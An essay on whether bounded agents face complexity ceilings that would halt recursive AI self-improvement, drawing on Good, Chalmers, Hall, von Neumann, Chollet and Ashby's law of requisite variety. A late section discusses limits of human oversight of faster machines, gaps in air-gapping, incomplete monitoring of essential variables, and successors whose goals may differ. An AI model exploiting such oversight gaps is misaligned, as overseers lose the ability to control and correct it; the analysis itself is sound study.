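# Limits to the complexity an intelligent agent can manage, and whether a smarter system would keep expanding its capacity

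## The argument for a limit, the reply, and the terms

An agent's complexity ceiling is the most complex system it can design, predict, change or keep under control. An agent here is anything that pursues a goal by observing, acting and observing again, such as a person, a company, or an AI model running in a loop with tools. People have such ceilings. For example, nobody can hold an entire modern operating system in mind at once. If every agent has one, an AI system that keeps improving itself might eventually become too complex to improve itself further. Alternatively, each improvement might raise the ceiling, so that the system never reaches it. Philosophers and computer scientists have defended both views.

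### The argument for a limit

The argument starts from bounded cognition, meaning thinking done with finite resources. "Successor" here means the next version of a system, either a modified version of itself or a new system it builds.

1. Every agent has finite memory, time, attention and computing power.
2. To design or control a system, an agent must represent that system well enough for the job.
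3. So every agent has a complexity ceiling.
4. A more capable successor is more complex than the system that builds it.
5. So self-improvement stops where the next successor would exceed the ceiling of the system that has to build it.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) argues that any system complex enough to improve itself may be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works. If the intelligence needed for self-understanding grows exponentially with complexity, a system that can at first analyse itself completely could lose that ability as it improves. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

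Earlier writers had similar worries. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected machines to overtake people, but described how this could fail to happen if hardware progress levelled off because people could not automate such complex design work. Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, quotes an essay in which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argue that the deeper scientists go into a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need. Allen and Greaves had in mind human scientists, whose abilities stay roughly fixed, unlike those of a self-improving machine.

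### The reply

1. Designing and controlling systems is intellectual work.
2. So a more capable successor can design and control more complex systems than its maker could. Its ceiling is higher.
3. So self-improvement continues as long as the ceiling rises at least as fast as the difficulty of the next step.

Someone who makes this reply can grant that cognition is bounded and that every agent has a ceiling. The only thing to deny is that one ceiling holds for the whole series. That leaves a comparison of two rates. Suppose, in invented units, that today's system has a ceiling of 100 and its next successor a complexity of 80, and that each generation raises the ceiling by 10% and the complexity of the following successor by 20%. After n generations, the system can build its successor only if

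100 × 1.1ⁿ ≥ 80 × 1.2ⁿ

This holds for n = 0, 1 and 2 but fails at n = 3, where the ceiling is 133 and the successor needs 138, so the series ends after three successors. If the two percentages were swapped, it would never end. Neither argument includes the real rates, though people have guessed at them. Ramez Naam, whom the essayist Gwern quotes, thinks a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard to create.

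### Good's argument and its missing step

The reply goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, but declined to guess on what principles. Chalmers (2010) quotes Good's central passage in *The Singularity*.

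This argument has a gap, because a machine that can design better machines than people can might still be unable to design one better than itself. Chalmers fills the gap by pointing out that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. By assumption, it can design a machine better than that, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor.

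Even so, the gains might shrink. Chalmers therefore states his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He writes G for some measured ability and G′(x) for the highest G among the systems that x can create. An explosion follows if we can create a system with a higher G than ours, and if G′ rises at least in proportion to G in the systems that come after us. G′(x) is also a limit on what x can create, but it limits ability instead of complexity.

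Chalmers's own example of how the thesis could fail is a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series designs one better than itself, and the series never ends, but the gains compound to no more than about 21% above the starting point. For the reply to work, smarter designers must have higher ceilings, and those ceilings must rise fast enough.

Chalmers's evidence is that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person decided whether the result was a computer or nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design such systems. Both objections seem right, and the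 second is a difficulty for the reply, which depends on design ability rising and not just intelligence. Chalmers allows for this by letting G stand for something narrower, such as programming ability. But he then needs a further argument that the abilities people care about, such as scientific ability, would rise along with it.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which then does the same. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which capability rises faster and faster. Yampolskiy counts self-improvement as recursive only if the system gets better at improving itself, which includes engineering a faster kind of memory but not buying more memory. In his example of how the process can stop, a program that optimises other programs for speed is applied to its own code. It might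 gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds.

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserved the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and added "We are not there yet". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a looser definition, under which the loop can include AI agents, people, automated tests and computing equipment, provided that each cycle's gains add to the capacity for the next. The looser definition affects the limit argument because the relevant ceiling is then that of the whole arrangement, which can divide up work that no single model could represent.

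Any such loop also needs an evaluator to determine whether a change was an improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that nearly all study improvement against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also rewrites its own criteria, is rare. A fixed evaluator alone can limit improvement. Once a program passes every test in a suite, for example, the suite can no longer show whether the next change helps.

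*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) applies the comparison of ceilings to AI agents that write code. If the set of changes an agent can reach stays the same, its gains shrink. An agent that rewrites its scaffold (the tools and instructions around the model) may bring new changes within reach, which raises its ceiling and lets it start improving again. But if the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay frozen, the ceiling eventually stops rising, at a level the weights determine.

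### Three senses of complexity

"More complex" can mean at least three things, and the limit argument looks different under each.

Description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A few lines of code can print the first million digits of pi, so those digits have a short description. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself.

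Computational complexity is how fast the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. A salesman who looks for the shortest round trip through ten cities by checking every possible one has 181,440 trips to check. With twenty cities, he has about 6 × 10¹⁶.

Structural complexity is how many parts a system has and how much they depend on one another. In a machine of 100 parts where any part can disturb any other, an engineer has 4,950 pairs to consider. Modularity, which means dividing a system into groups of parts that people can understand and change separately, reduces that number. With ten modules of ten parts each, there are 45 pairs inside each module and 45 pairs of modules, or 495 in all.

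An object can be complex in one sense and simple in another. The coin-toss record has a long description but almost no structure, since changing one toss doesn't affect the others. A program that plays the board game Go perfectly has a short description, because it just follows every possible continuation to the end of the game and picks the best move, but no computer could finish running it.

This casts doubt on the premise that a more capable successor is more complex. If complexity means description length, the premise may be false, because a better program can be shorter than the one it replaces. Yampolskiy expects that systems near an upper limit of intelligence would shrink their source code to gain speed. The mathematician John von Neumann, writing about machines that build other machines, described "complication" as "the potentiality to do things" (quoted in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang,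 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*). He thought there was a critical size below which machines can make only simpler machines and above which they can make more complex ones. In his sense, a more capable successor is more complex by definition, but it may not be harder to represent, and the proposed ceiling is on what an agent can represent. The limit argument needs one meaning of complexity that works in every step, and structural complexity looks like the best candidate. Whether more capable AI systems must have more structural complexity is a factual question.

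### Building, predicting, changing and controlling

The premise that an agent must represent a system well enough "for the job" covers several jobs. Building a system means producing something that passes some test. Predicting it means knowing beforehand what it will do. Changing it means altering one behaviour without spoiling the others. Controlling it means keeping it within set bounds and correcting it when it leaves them. An agent may have a different complexity limit for each job.

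AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, plays both games far better than its makers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) asks whether this makes it more intelligent than they are. Its engineers built it even though they couldn't predict its moves. Anyone who could reliably predict them could play as well as AlphaZero does. The engineers still kept control, because a program that only outputs moves is easy to switch off.

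The argument for a limit is weakest for building, because an agent can perhaps build what it does not understand. It is stronger for control. Good seems to have recognized this difficulty. In the passage as Vinge quotes it, the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", so people would depend on the machine for a method they could not work out themselves. Checking may also lag behind building. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that an agent with a limited budget cannot in general certify that its successor is generally intelligent, though it can measure progress on the tasks it tries. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as its model Claude writes it. Capability could therefore keep growing past the point where anyone can vouch for the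 result, unless people insist on stopping there.

Thinking faster also differs from thinking better. Vinge calls a sped-up human-like mind "weak superhumanity" and doubts that a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. More speed raises a limit only where time is the constraint, and sometimes only slightly. The salesman's problem roughly illustrates the difference. With a computer a thousand times faster, he can solve the problem for 22 cities instead of 20 in the same time. With a better method, which stores the shortest routes through smaller groups of cities and reuses them, he can solve it for about 44 on the old computer, if it has enough memory.

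### Where the process might end

Even if the limit argument is right, it doesn't follow that machines will stop near human level, because none of its five steps includes a number that would put the limit there. Chalmers considers two ways machines could stop near that level. Minds much better than ours might be impossible, or they might be possible but beyond our ability to create. He finds neither likely, and says it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound on intelligence.

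A limit far above human level is much easier to defend. Yampolskiy argues that physics guarantees a limit on computation, and therefore on intelligence, but that we are "probably very far" from it. A process that stopped at that limit would still seem to people to have produced superintelligence.

Or there may be no ceiling, only slower and slower gains. Thorstad is closest to this view. He argues that good ideas get harder to find and that design ability will stop keeping pace, not that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. Slow gains would rule out an explosion, but they can still add up. If a system starts at 100 and each generation adds 10 points, the percentage gain falls every time, but the system still passes 1,000 after about 90 generations and keeps growing. The series in which the percentage gain halves each time levels off at about 121. Whether growth levels off depends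 on how quickly the gains shrink, and that depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers points out that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one. A claim that gains are slowing therefore needs a measure tied to something outside the scale, such as which tasks the system can do.

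## Analogies from animals, evolution and science

Von Neumann's critical size comes from lectures he gave at the University of Illinois in 1949. Arthur Burks, who edited von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), partly reconstructed the text of the lectures from a bad transcript. Von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine can build a machine more complex than itself, and noticed that both yes and no seem like obvious answers. Living things can do it, since simple organisms have complicated descendants. But a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of it plus rules for assembling it, which would mean that complexity can only fall from parent to offspring.

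### Von Neumann's critical size

His way out was a design on paper. A machine floats among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches and welding devices. It has three components:

1. A constructor, A, takes a description of any machine and builds that machine, using up the description.
2. A copier, B, turns one description into two.
3. A controller, C, runs B and then A, attaches the spare description to the new machine, and cuts both loose.

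If A + B + C starts with a description of itself, it builds another A + B + C with a copy of that description attached, so it reproduces. If the description also covers an extra device D, the offspring is A + B + C + D, which has more parts than the machine that built it. A random error in the part of the description that covers D produces offspring with a different D, which they pass on. An error in the part that covers A, B or C usually makes the offspring sterile.

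Von Neumann thought the critical size was a minimum number of parts, and concluded that building ever more complex machines "can become explosive" above it. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions for parts like his, but had no good estimate and no settled definition of complexity. A later paper, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, makes the idea more exact by giving each entity a "generation rank". It proves that rank falls from parent to descendant in most cases, and that an entity must reach a threshold to avoid this.

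This refutes the idea that nothing can build something more complex than itself. It is a much weaker objection to the argument for a limit, because the constructor doesn't invent the descriptions it follows. Von Neumann pointed out that a description of a machine is as complex as the machine, so the parent already carried the complexity of D on its tape. In nature, new descriptions come from mutation and selection. A factory that has the plans for a better factory can build it, but may be no help in designing the one after that, and design is where a self-improving system would get stuck according to the argument for a limit.

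In the same lectures, von Neumann guessed at a ceiling on the complexity human engineers could manage. He considered a computer with 5,000 vacuum tubes, each operating 100,000 times a second. To run for about seven hours between errors, it could have only one failure in roughly 10¹³ tube operations, and tubes were not that reliable. Engineers coped by stopping the machine at the first error and repeatedly dividing it in two to find the fault, but this method fails when there are many faults at once. Von Neumann thought artificial machines might be close to the limit of complexity without a much better theory, but warned that such statements "can sound awfully ridiculous 5 years later". The ceiling was real for vacuum tubes and the repair methods of 1949, but engineers got past it by changing both, and chips now hold billions of transistors.

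### Hall's arguments against unlimited self-improvement

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, looks for a similar threshold in learning. He calls a learner "universal" if it can improve itself without limit. This requires more than being able to build an equal, since people might build a machine exactly as intelligent as themselves, which builds another just like it, and so on without progress.

Three of his arguments count against universality. One is that every animal we know of has a ceiling. Chimpanzees learn, but they could never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. People learn quickly in childhood and then level off, and nobody has ever shown runaway self-improvement. This is good evidence that a mind with a fixed brain has a ceiling, but much weaker evidence about a machine that can change its own workings, because no chimpanzee can add neurons or rewrite the way it learns.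 The ceiling did move over generations, since humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor from about five million years ago.

Another argument comes from AI's past failures. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, listed self-improvement as a topic. Fifty years later, Hall found that programs either learned only within a predefined area or were general only because people had programmed them to be. Even AM and Eurisko, which came closest, eventually stalled. Some researchers called the hope of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall agreed with them about the programs people had tried, but doubted that the same was true of all possible programs. He was right to be cautious, since language models now learn across many fields and write working programs. This doesn't show that they can improve without limit, but it does show that fifty years of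 failure proved little about what programs could do twenty years later.

His last argument against universality concerns inductive bias, meaning whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. Given 2, 4 and 8, one learner might expect 16 because each number doubles, while another might expect 14 because the gaps are 2, 4 and perhaps 6. A learner with no bias couldn't predict anything, and one with a strong bias learns fast where the bias fits and badly elsewhere. He concludes that any learner good enough to be useful must be limited in what it can learn.

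No learner is best at every imaginable problem, but a self-improving system only has to deal with the actual world, which has a great deal of regularity. It may also be able to replace a bad bias with a better one. Hall himself answers that individuals often have the wrong bias, but a community can try many and eventually find one that fits.

### His arguments for it

Hall's most abstract argument for universality uses algorithmic probability, a method of prediction developed by Ray Solomonoff. It uses every program that could have produced the data so far, giving shorter programs more weight. In principle it finds any regularity in the data. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Hall sees no barrier to better and better approximations, and thinks this rules out any proof that learning must stop at a fixed level. But even if a better approximation always exists, it might require more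 resources than a finite agent has.

Two of Hall's analogies come from biology. When he wrote, no engineered manufacturing system could reproduce itself, but living cells do. Someone who argued from engineering experience that self-reproduction was impossible would have been wrong, and the same could be true of self-improvement. The analogy shows that engineers' failure to build something doesn't prove it impossible, but it isn't an example of improvement, since a cell normally makes another cell much like itself.

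Evolution is a better example because its products did become more complex. Hall compares it to a program that searches for useful structures. Larger structures can be changed in more ways, which makes the search harder, so evolution "should have run out of steam" at single-celled life. Since it didn't, he infers that something about how genes encode organisms keeps useful changes easy enough to find, and that programmers might be able to copy it.

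The comparison has weak points. Evolution had billions of years and enormous populations, and many lineages, such as bacteria, stayed simple. Natural selection also never stops testing organisms, and surviving and reproducing get harder as competitors and predators improve, whereas a program that has passed all its tests needs somebody to write new ones.

Hall also argues from the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The two species have almost the same genes, but there were only about 100,000 chimpanzees left, a number human births could match in about eight hours. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, but by Hall's account their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. He concludes that our ancestors crossed a mental watershed and acquired a general, unlimited ability to learn.

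There are other explanations. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, partly credits the human thumb, because a chimpanzee's hand can't manipulate objects well enough to create technology. Larger populations that shared more ideas could also explain much of the difference between us and Neanderthals. Even if there was a mental watershed, we can't tell from a single crossing whether it was the last. We could be as unaware of what we lack as chimpanzees are.

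Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing case. A single scientist has limited memory, grows old, and may cling to a mistaken theory. Science as a whole outlives its members and has replaced its basic assumptions many times, with no apparent upper bound. Hall reasons that if people can build a human-level machine, they can build a community of them. He speculates that the average person falls just below the threshold for universality and that research scientists, whose IQ he puts at about 140, are above it. He concludes that unlimited self-improvement needs a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and that any takeoff would therefore be slower than people had imagined.

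The analogy is only partial. Science has improved its methods, instruments and computers, but it hasn't redesigned scientists' brains, so it is an example of learning without a visible limit, which is not quite what Hall set out to find. An endless supply of discoveries also doesn't guarantee a steady pace, and each advance has come to need more and more researchers. A community of AIs might also lack the variety that Hall's answer to inductive bias depends on. A thousand copies of one model could share a blind spot, whereas human science has had outsiders like Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift when most geologists rejected it. Unlike scientists, however, the AIs themselves could be redesigned.

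Hall expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI. Instead, language models became useful programmers while people still drove most trucks. This undermines one of Hall's reasons for expecting self-improvement to start slowly, since programming is among the skills it needs most.

### The complexity brake

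In their 2011 essay, "The Singularity Isn't Near", Allen and Greaves disputed inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. The essay focuses mostly on understanding the brain. In a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves wrote that Kurzweil's timetable would require massively faster progress in "understanding every facet of the human brain".

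A passage that Kling quotes contrasts the brain with a computer, whose memory consists of billions of identical transistors in regular rows. Evolution refined each structure in the brain for its own job, so what scientists learn about one may not help much with the next. Knowing the parts isn't enough either. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* includes the example of a bird, whose flight couldn't be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone.

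The brake is a generalisation from some sciences, not a law. One reader of Kling's post objected that the world was hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Another replied that Newton revealed complexity nobody had known about. Both have a point, because a good theory makes known facts easier to handle and also reveals new ones to explain. Nobody can predict which effect will be larger in the study of the brain.

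Kurzweil had already responded to this kind of objection in 2006. He argued that the design of the brain is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain, because the design is in the genome. The human genome has three billion letters of two bits each, or about 800 million bytes in his rounded figure. Much of it is repetitive, and he estimated that it compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes. By 2010 his estimate was about 50 million. In an earlier exchange, Edge's *One Half an Argument*, his figure was 23 million bytes, and he estimated that a record of the brain's 100 trillion connections would hold a million times as much information as the genome. His ratios therefore differ by a factor of a thousand, but in all of his accounts the design is far simpler than the finished brain.

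Biologists objected that the genome isn't a blueprint. Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, by the biologist PZ Myers, argues that the design unfolds during development, as proteins and cells interact. The NESS's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) adds that the brain needs input to organise itself. The visual cortex, for example, doesn't develop properly without visual stimulation. The post also disputes Kurzweil's claim that the cortex is largely one module repeated about a billion times, arguing that each repetition may have its own meaningful pattern of connections.

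A commenter in the online discussion *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* points out that unfolding can't create useful design from nothing. The computer game Minecraft generates whole worlds from a short number called a seed, but a player would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ seeds to get a world containing one particular useful arrangement that takes 100 bits to specify. By the same reasoning, whatever is useful in the brain's design has to come from the genome, the cell that reads it, the laws of chemistry or the environment. Kurzweil's figure leaves out some of those sources, but his basic point about description length still holds.

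It doesn't follow that the brain is easy to understand. Allen and Greaves were concerned with structural complexity, and a short description can produce a structure with a vast number of interacting parts. To work out from the genome what a brain will do, a scientist would have to trace how trillions of molecular interactions build it. A short recipe helps most if someone can find one and run it without understanding everything it produces.

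### Building without understanding

Cannon (2011) makes this objection in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that people can scan, model and simulate a system they do not understand. This also casts doubt on the limit argument's second premise, that an agent must represent a system well enough to design it.

Evolution is the clearest counterexample, because it produced human brains without having any representation of a brain. In 1950, Turing estimated that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day, might write an intelligent program in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. As Hall recounts, Turing proposed a shortcut similar to evolution's, which was to program a child's mind and then educate it, hoping that a child's brain contained "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

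Modern AI has largely followed Turing's advice. To train a neural network, engineers choose its general layout and a measure of error. An algorithm then adjusts the network's numbers, often many billions of them, in small steps that reduce the error on examples. Nobody chooses the individual numbers or can say what most of them do after training. A quite short program can produce an enormous trained network, much like Kurzweil's genome and brain. The engineers don't fully understand the training process either. In a quotation posted by Willison (2018), François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, described colleagues relying on "folklore and magic spells".

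So the premise, as stated, is false for building. The builder needs a process that produces candidates, a way to tell better ones from worse, and enough computing power to keep going, but not a detailed picture of the result. Allen and Greaves had already included this route among the three they listed, since a trained network is software that people created from scratch without a full theory of the brain. The complexity brake may well describe neuroscience correctly but have little to do with how soon machines match people.

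Controlling a system is different from predicting what it will do. Natural selection favoured a desire for sex because sex led to children, but people later invented contraception, which natural selection could not foresee or quickly correct. Developers of neural networks have more control, because they can test a model, retrain it or switch it off. But they test only a sample of situations, and retraining that fixes one behaviour can disturb others. An AI system with limited understanding might still train a more capable successor this way, but it might not understand the successor well enough to tell whether they shared the same goals.

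Building without understanding is also inefficient. Most of von Neumann's random mutations are fatal or useless, and evolution produced an immense number of failures along with its successes. Training a neural network is far more efficient, because the algorithm calculates which changes reduce the error, but it still takes a great deal of data and computing power. A builder that understands more can avoid many of the failures, so a limit on understanding could slow self-improvement considerably without ending it.

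### Chollet and Yudkowsky

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet argues that intelligence is "situational" and that general intelligence does not exist, according to his summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. In his view, a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He holds that most human intelligence is in our civilisation, not our brains, and that the environment is currently the bottleneck, so a better brain alone would achieve little. This argument doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the brain.

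Chollet also thinks that self-improvement meets growing resistance. *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a reader's summary of the essay, says that going from level n to level n + 1 may take relatively more intelligence than going from n − 1 to n did. Exponential growth in effort could then run into exponentially growing bottlenecks. According to Mind Matters (2018), Chollet expects intelligence to keep increasing as civilisation and AI advance, but only linearly, as he believes has happened in science.

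Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered within weeks in the institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its holders almost supernatural control over their surroundings. Yudkowsky replies that this is a good description of how a chimpanzee would see a human, and that the civilisation of 2017 could seem magical to someone from 1517. He also argues that not everything depends on recursive self-improvement, because AI can advance quickly without it. Go programs, for example, had recently become much better very fast without redesigning themselves.

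The chimpanzee comparison is a strong reply to the claim that brains aren't the bottleneck. A chimpanzee raised in a human home has access to much of our environment but still doesn't learn physics. But the comparison between 1517 and 2017 supports Chollet's view at least as much. People had about the same brains in both years, while the knowledge, tools and institutions around them changed. Together, the comparisons suggest that ability depends on both brain and civilisation, and that a large shortage of either limits what the other can achieve.

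A lot then depends on how much of civilisation an AI can use. Language models train on a large part of what people have written, so they start ahead of a lone human without a culture. They can also work with one another and use software tools. Experiments in the physical world are harder to speed up, and a much smarter system might still have to wait months for drug trial results. Chollet's bottleneck is therefore more convincing for medicine than for mathematics or programming, where a machine can often check its work in seconds.

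His appeal to science also supports slower growth better than it supports a ceiling, because linear progress never levels off. Machines that improved linearly would still pass human level eventually, although that might take a very long time.

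## What mathematics and physics rule out

Only a theorem or a law of physics can rule something out, while an analogy can at most make a limit look likely or unlikely. Such theorems and laws apply to any possible mind that meets their conditions, so whether they constrain a self-improving AI system depends on whether it would meet those conditions.

### The law of requisite variety

The best-known limit on control comes from W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he presents it as a game. Player D, for disturbance, picks a row of the table below. Player R, for regulator, sees D's choice and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wants it to be *a*.

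| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If R loses column γ, it can still get *a* against rows 1 and 2, but row 3 now gives *c* or *b*, so at least two different outcomes will occur. If R has only one column, D decides which of the three outcomes occurs.

The general rule assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column. R can then produce any given outcome against at most one row per column, so with r rows and c columns there must be at least r/c different outcomes. Nine disturbances and three responses, for example, leave at least three outcomes. In logarithms, this becomes

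V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

where V, the variety, is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. This is the law of requisite variety. The only way for R to reduce the variety of outcomes further is to have more responses.

R also needs to know what D has done, so a regulator can't do better than its communication channels allow. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His news comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. He therefore receives at most 576,000 bits a day about manoeuvres with a variety of 10 million, so he can counter less than 6% of that variety, however clever he is.

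This looks very much like a limit on how much complexity a regulator can control. If the regulator's capacity is fixed, rearranging its internal parts won't get it past that limit. Ashby applied this to ecologists, economists and psychotherapists, who may all have to choose which parts of a very complex system to control.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objects that Ashby's law is only "a limited tautology", and that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss good options. Ashby would have agreed with part of this, since he wrote that the law owes nothing to experiment and concerns only how a table can be arranged. A tautology can still be useful, but whoever applies it has to check that the real situation fits the table.

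Often it doesn't fit, because a single response can give the same outcome for many disturbances. A tortoise's shell makes all sorts of blows harmless without any response from the tortoise. Ashby's more general version of the law therefore subtracts another term for this effect, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls buffering:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K

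Principia Cybernetica Web points out that an often-quoted stronger version, in which a regulator needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, is false in general. A bacterium looking for food has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, yet it copes with a complicated environment.

### How a small regulator manages a large system

A thermostat with two settings can keep a room comfortable even though the room contains about 10²⁷ molecules of gas. It only has to control the temperature, not the position of each molecule. Ashby calls such quantities essential variables, and argues that the difficulty of regulating a system depends on the variety of the disturbances that threaten these variables, not on the system's size in itself.

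That variety may also be smaller than it looks. Ten gauges that each read high or low have 1,024 possible combinations, but if all ten follow the weather outside, only two occur. Ashby calls this a constraint, and says finding one can turn an impossible regulation problem into a possible one. So a more intelligent regulator could control more than a less intelligent one with the same number of responses, by noticing patterns the other missed. This supports the reply to the limit argument, but only where there are patterns to find.

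Ashby's other way round the limit is to build a regulator. In one of his examples, twenty men can't keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity by adjusting the controls themselves, but they may be able to maintain 2,000 air conditioners that do. In another, a water bath needs 100 corrections a day for a year, each a choice between heating and cooling, which comes to 36,500 bits. If making a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of choices, those 1,000 bits replace the 36,500 needed to make the corrections by hand.

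This is consistent with the law because most of the air conditioners' information comes from the rooms and never has to pass through the men. Similarly, a crane obeys the law of conservation of energy when its driver lifts a locomotive by moving a lever, because the energy comes from the crane's fuel. Ashby, who formulated the law, states that when one regulator builds another, the capacity of the second "is not bounded by" that of the first. For example, genes build a brain that then learns far more from its surroundings than the genes could specify. Ashby concluded that people could deliberately amplify intelligence in the same way.

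### Does a regulator need a model?

The limit argument's second premise was that an agent must represent a system well enough for the job. When the job is control, the usual mathematical support for this premise is the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, concluded that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, which means roughly that the two share a pattern, as an accurate map does with the countryside. If every regulator needed a complete map of its system, nothing could control a system more complex than itself.

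The proof supports much less than that. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* argues that the claim is "simply false" if making a model has its usual meaning of reconstructing a system's structure from information about it. Conant and Ashby prove that the best regulator, if it adds no unnecessary randomness, is equivalent to one that works out the state of the system and then picks a response to that state. In the game above, the winning R answers each row with a different column, so anyone who sees R's answer can tell which row D picked. The "model" is only this correspondence, which a lookup table with three entries also has.

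Even this modest version has critics. A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* cites the mathematical physicist John Baez, who doubts that the original paper proves what it set out to prove. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that the original paper has over 1,700 citations but makes misleading claims and never clearly states what it shows. Wentworth offers a repaired theorem that gives a fairly general condition under which the best and smallest regulator must build an internal model.

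*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that researchers have built many artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent internal model. It proves that an observer can still interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as if it had one. Because the observer supplies this interpretation, it takes up none of the agent's memory and so can't limit the agent.

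All of these theorems allow a regulator to be simpler than the system it regulates. A model of the essential variables is enough, and a regulator that only has to be adequate can ignore many differences that the best possible one would use.

### People in charge of a more complex machine

The law of requisite variety is more worrying for people who oversee an AI system than for the system itself. Someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through about 115,000 words in an eight-hour day. A model that writes 50 words a second produces that many in less than 40 minutes, and its developers can run thousands of copies. If any of those words might need its own correction, the overseers are in the same position as the general with ten signallers. People may reach the limit of the complexity they can control while the machine is still far from the limit of what it can build.

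People can use the same methods as other small regulators, the simplest of which is buffering. Taking a computer off every network closes most of a program's routes to the outside world at once, although malware can still cross the gap on a USB drive. Switching a program off deals with many different faults in the same way. But both measures also block much of what makes the machine useful, and someone still has to notice when the program needs to be switched off.

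Overseers can also limit their control to the variables that matter, such as whether the machine moves money or contacts an outside server. This works well for a thermostat because everybody knows temperature is what matters. If a machine can act in ways its overseers haven't thought of, their list of essential variables may be incomplete, and a regulator can't protect a variable it doesn't measure.

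People can also have other machines do the checking, as Ashby's mechanics did. Of the three methods, I think only this one could keep up with a machine that keeps improving.

It still depends on people choosing the right checker at the start, and on the checker not having the same faults as the machine it checks. Whether a system could prove that its successor is trustworthy is a separate problem with its own theorems.

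### Can a program write a more complex program?

Another argument for a ceiling uses description length. If a program reads no data and prints a second program, then the first program is itself a description of the second. The successor's shortest description therefore can't be longer than the original program, apart from a small constant. If the original does read data, the data count as part of the description:

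K(successor) ≤ length of the program + length of its inputs + a constant

K is description length. A 1,000-bit program that takes no input can print a million-bit program, but only one regular enough to compress to about 1,000 bits.

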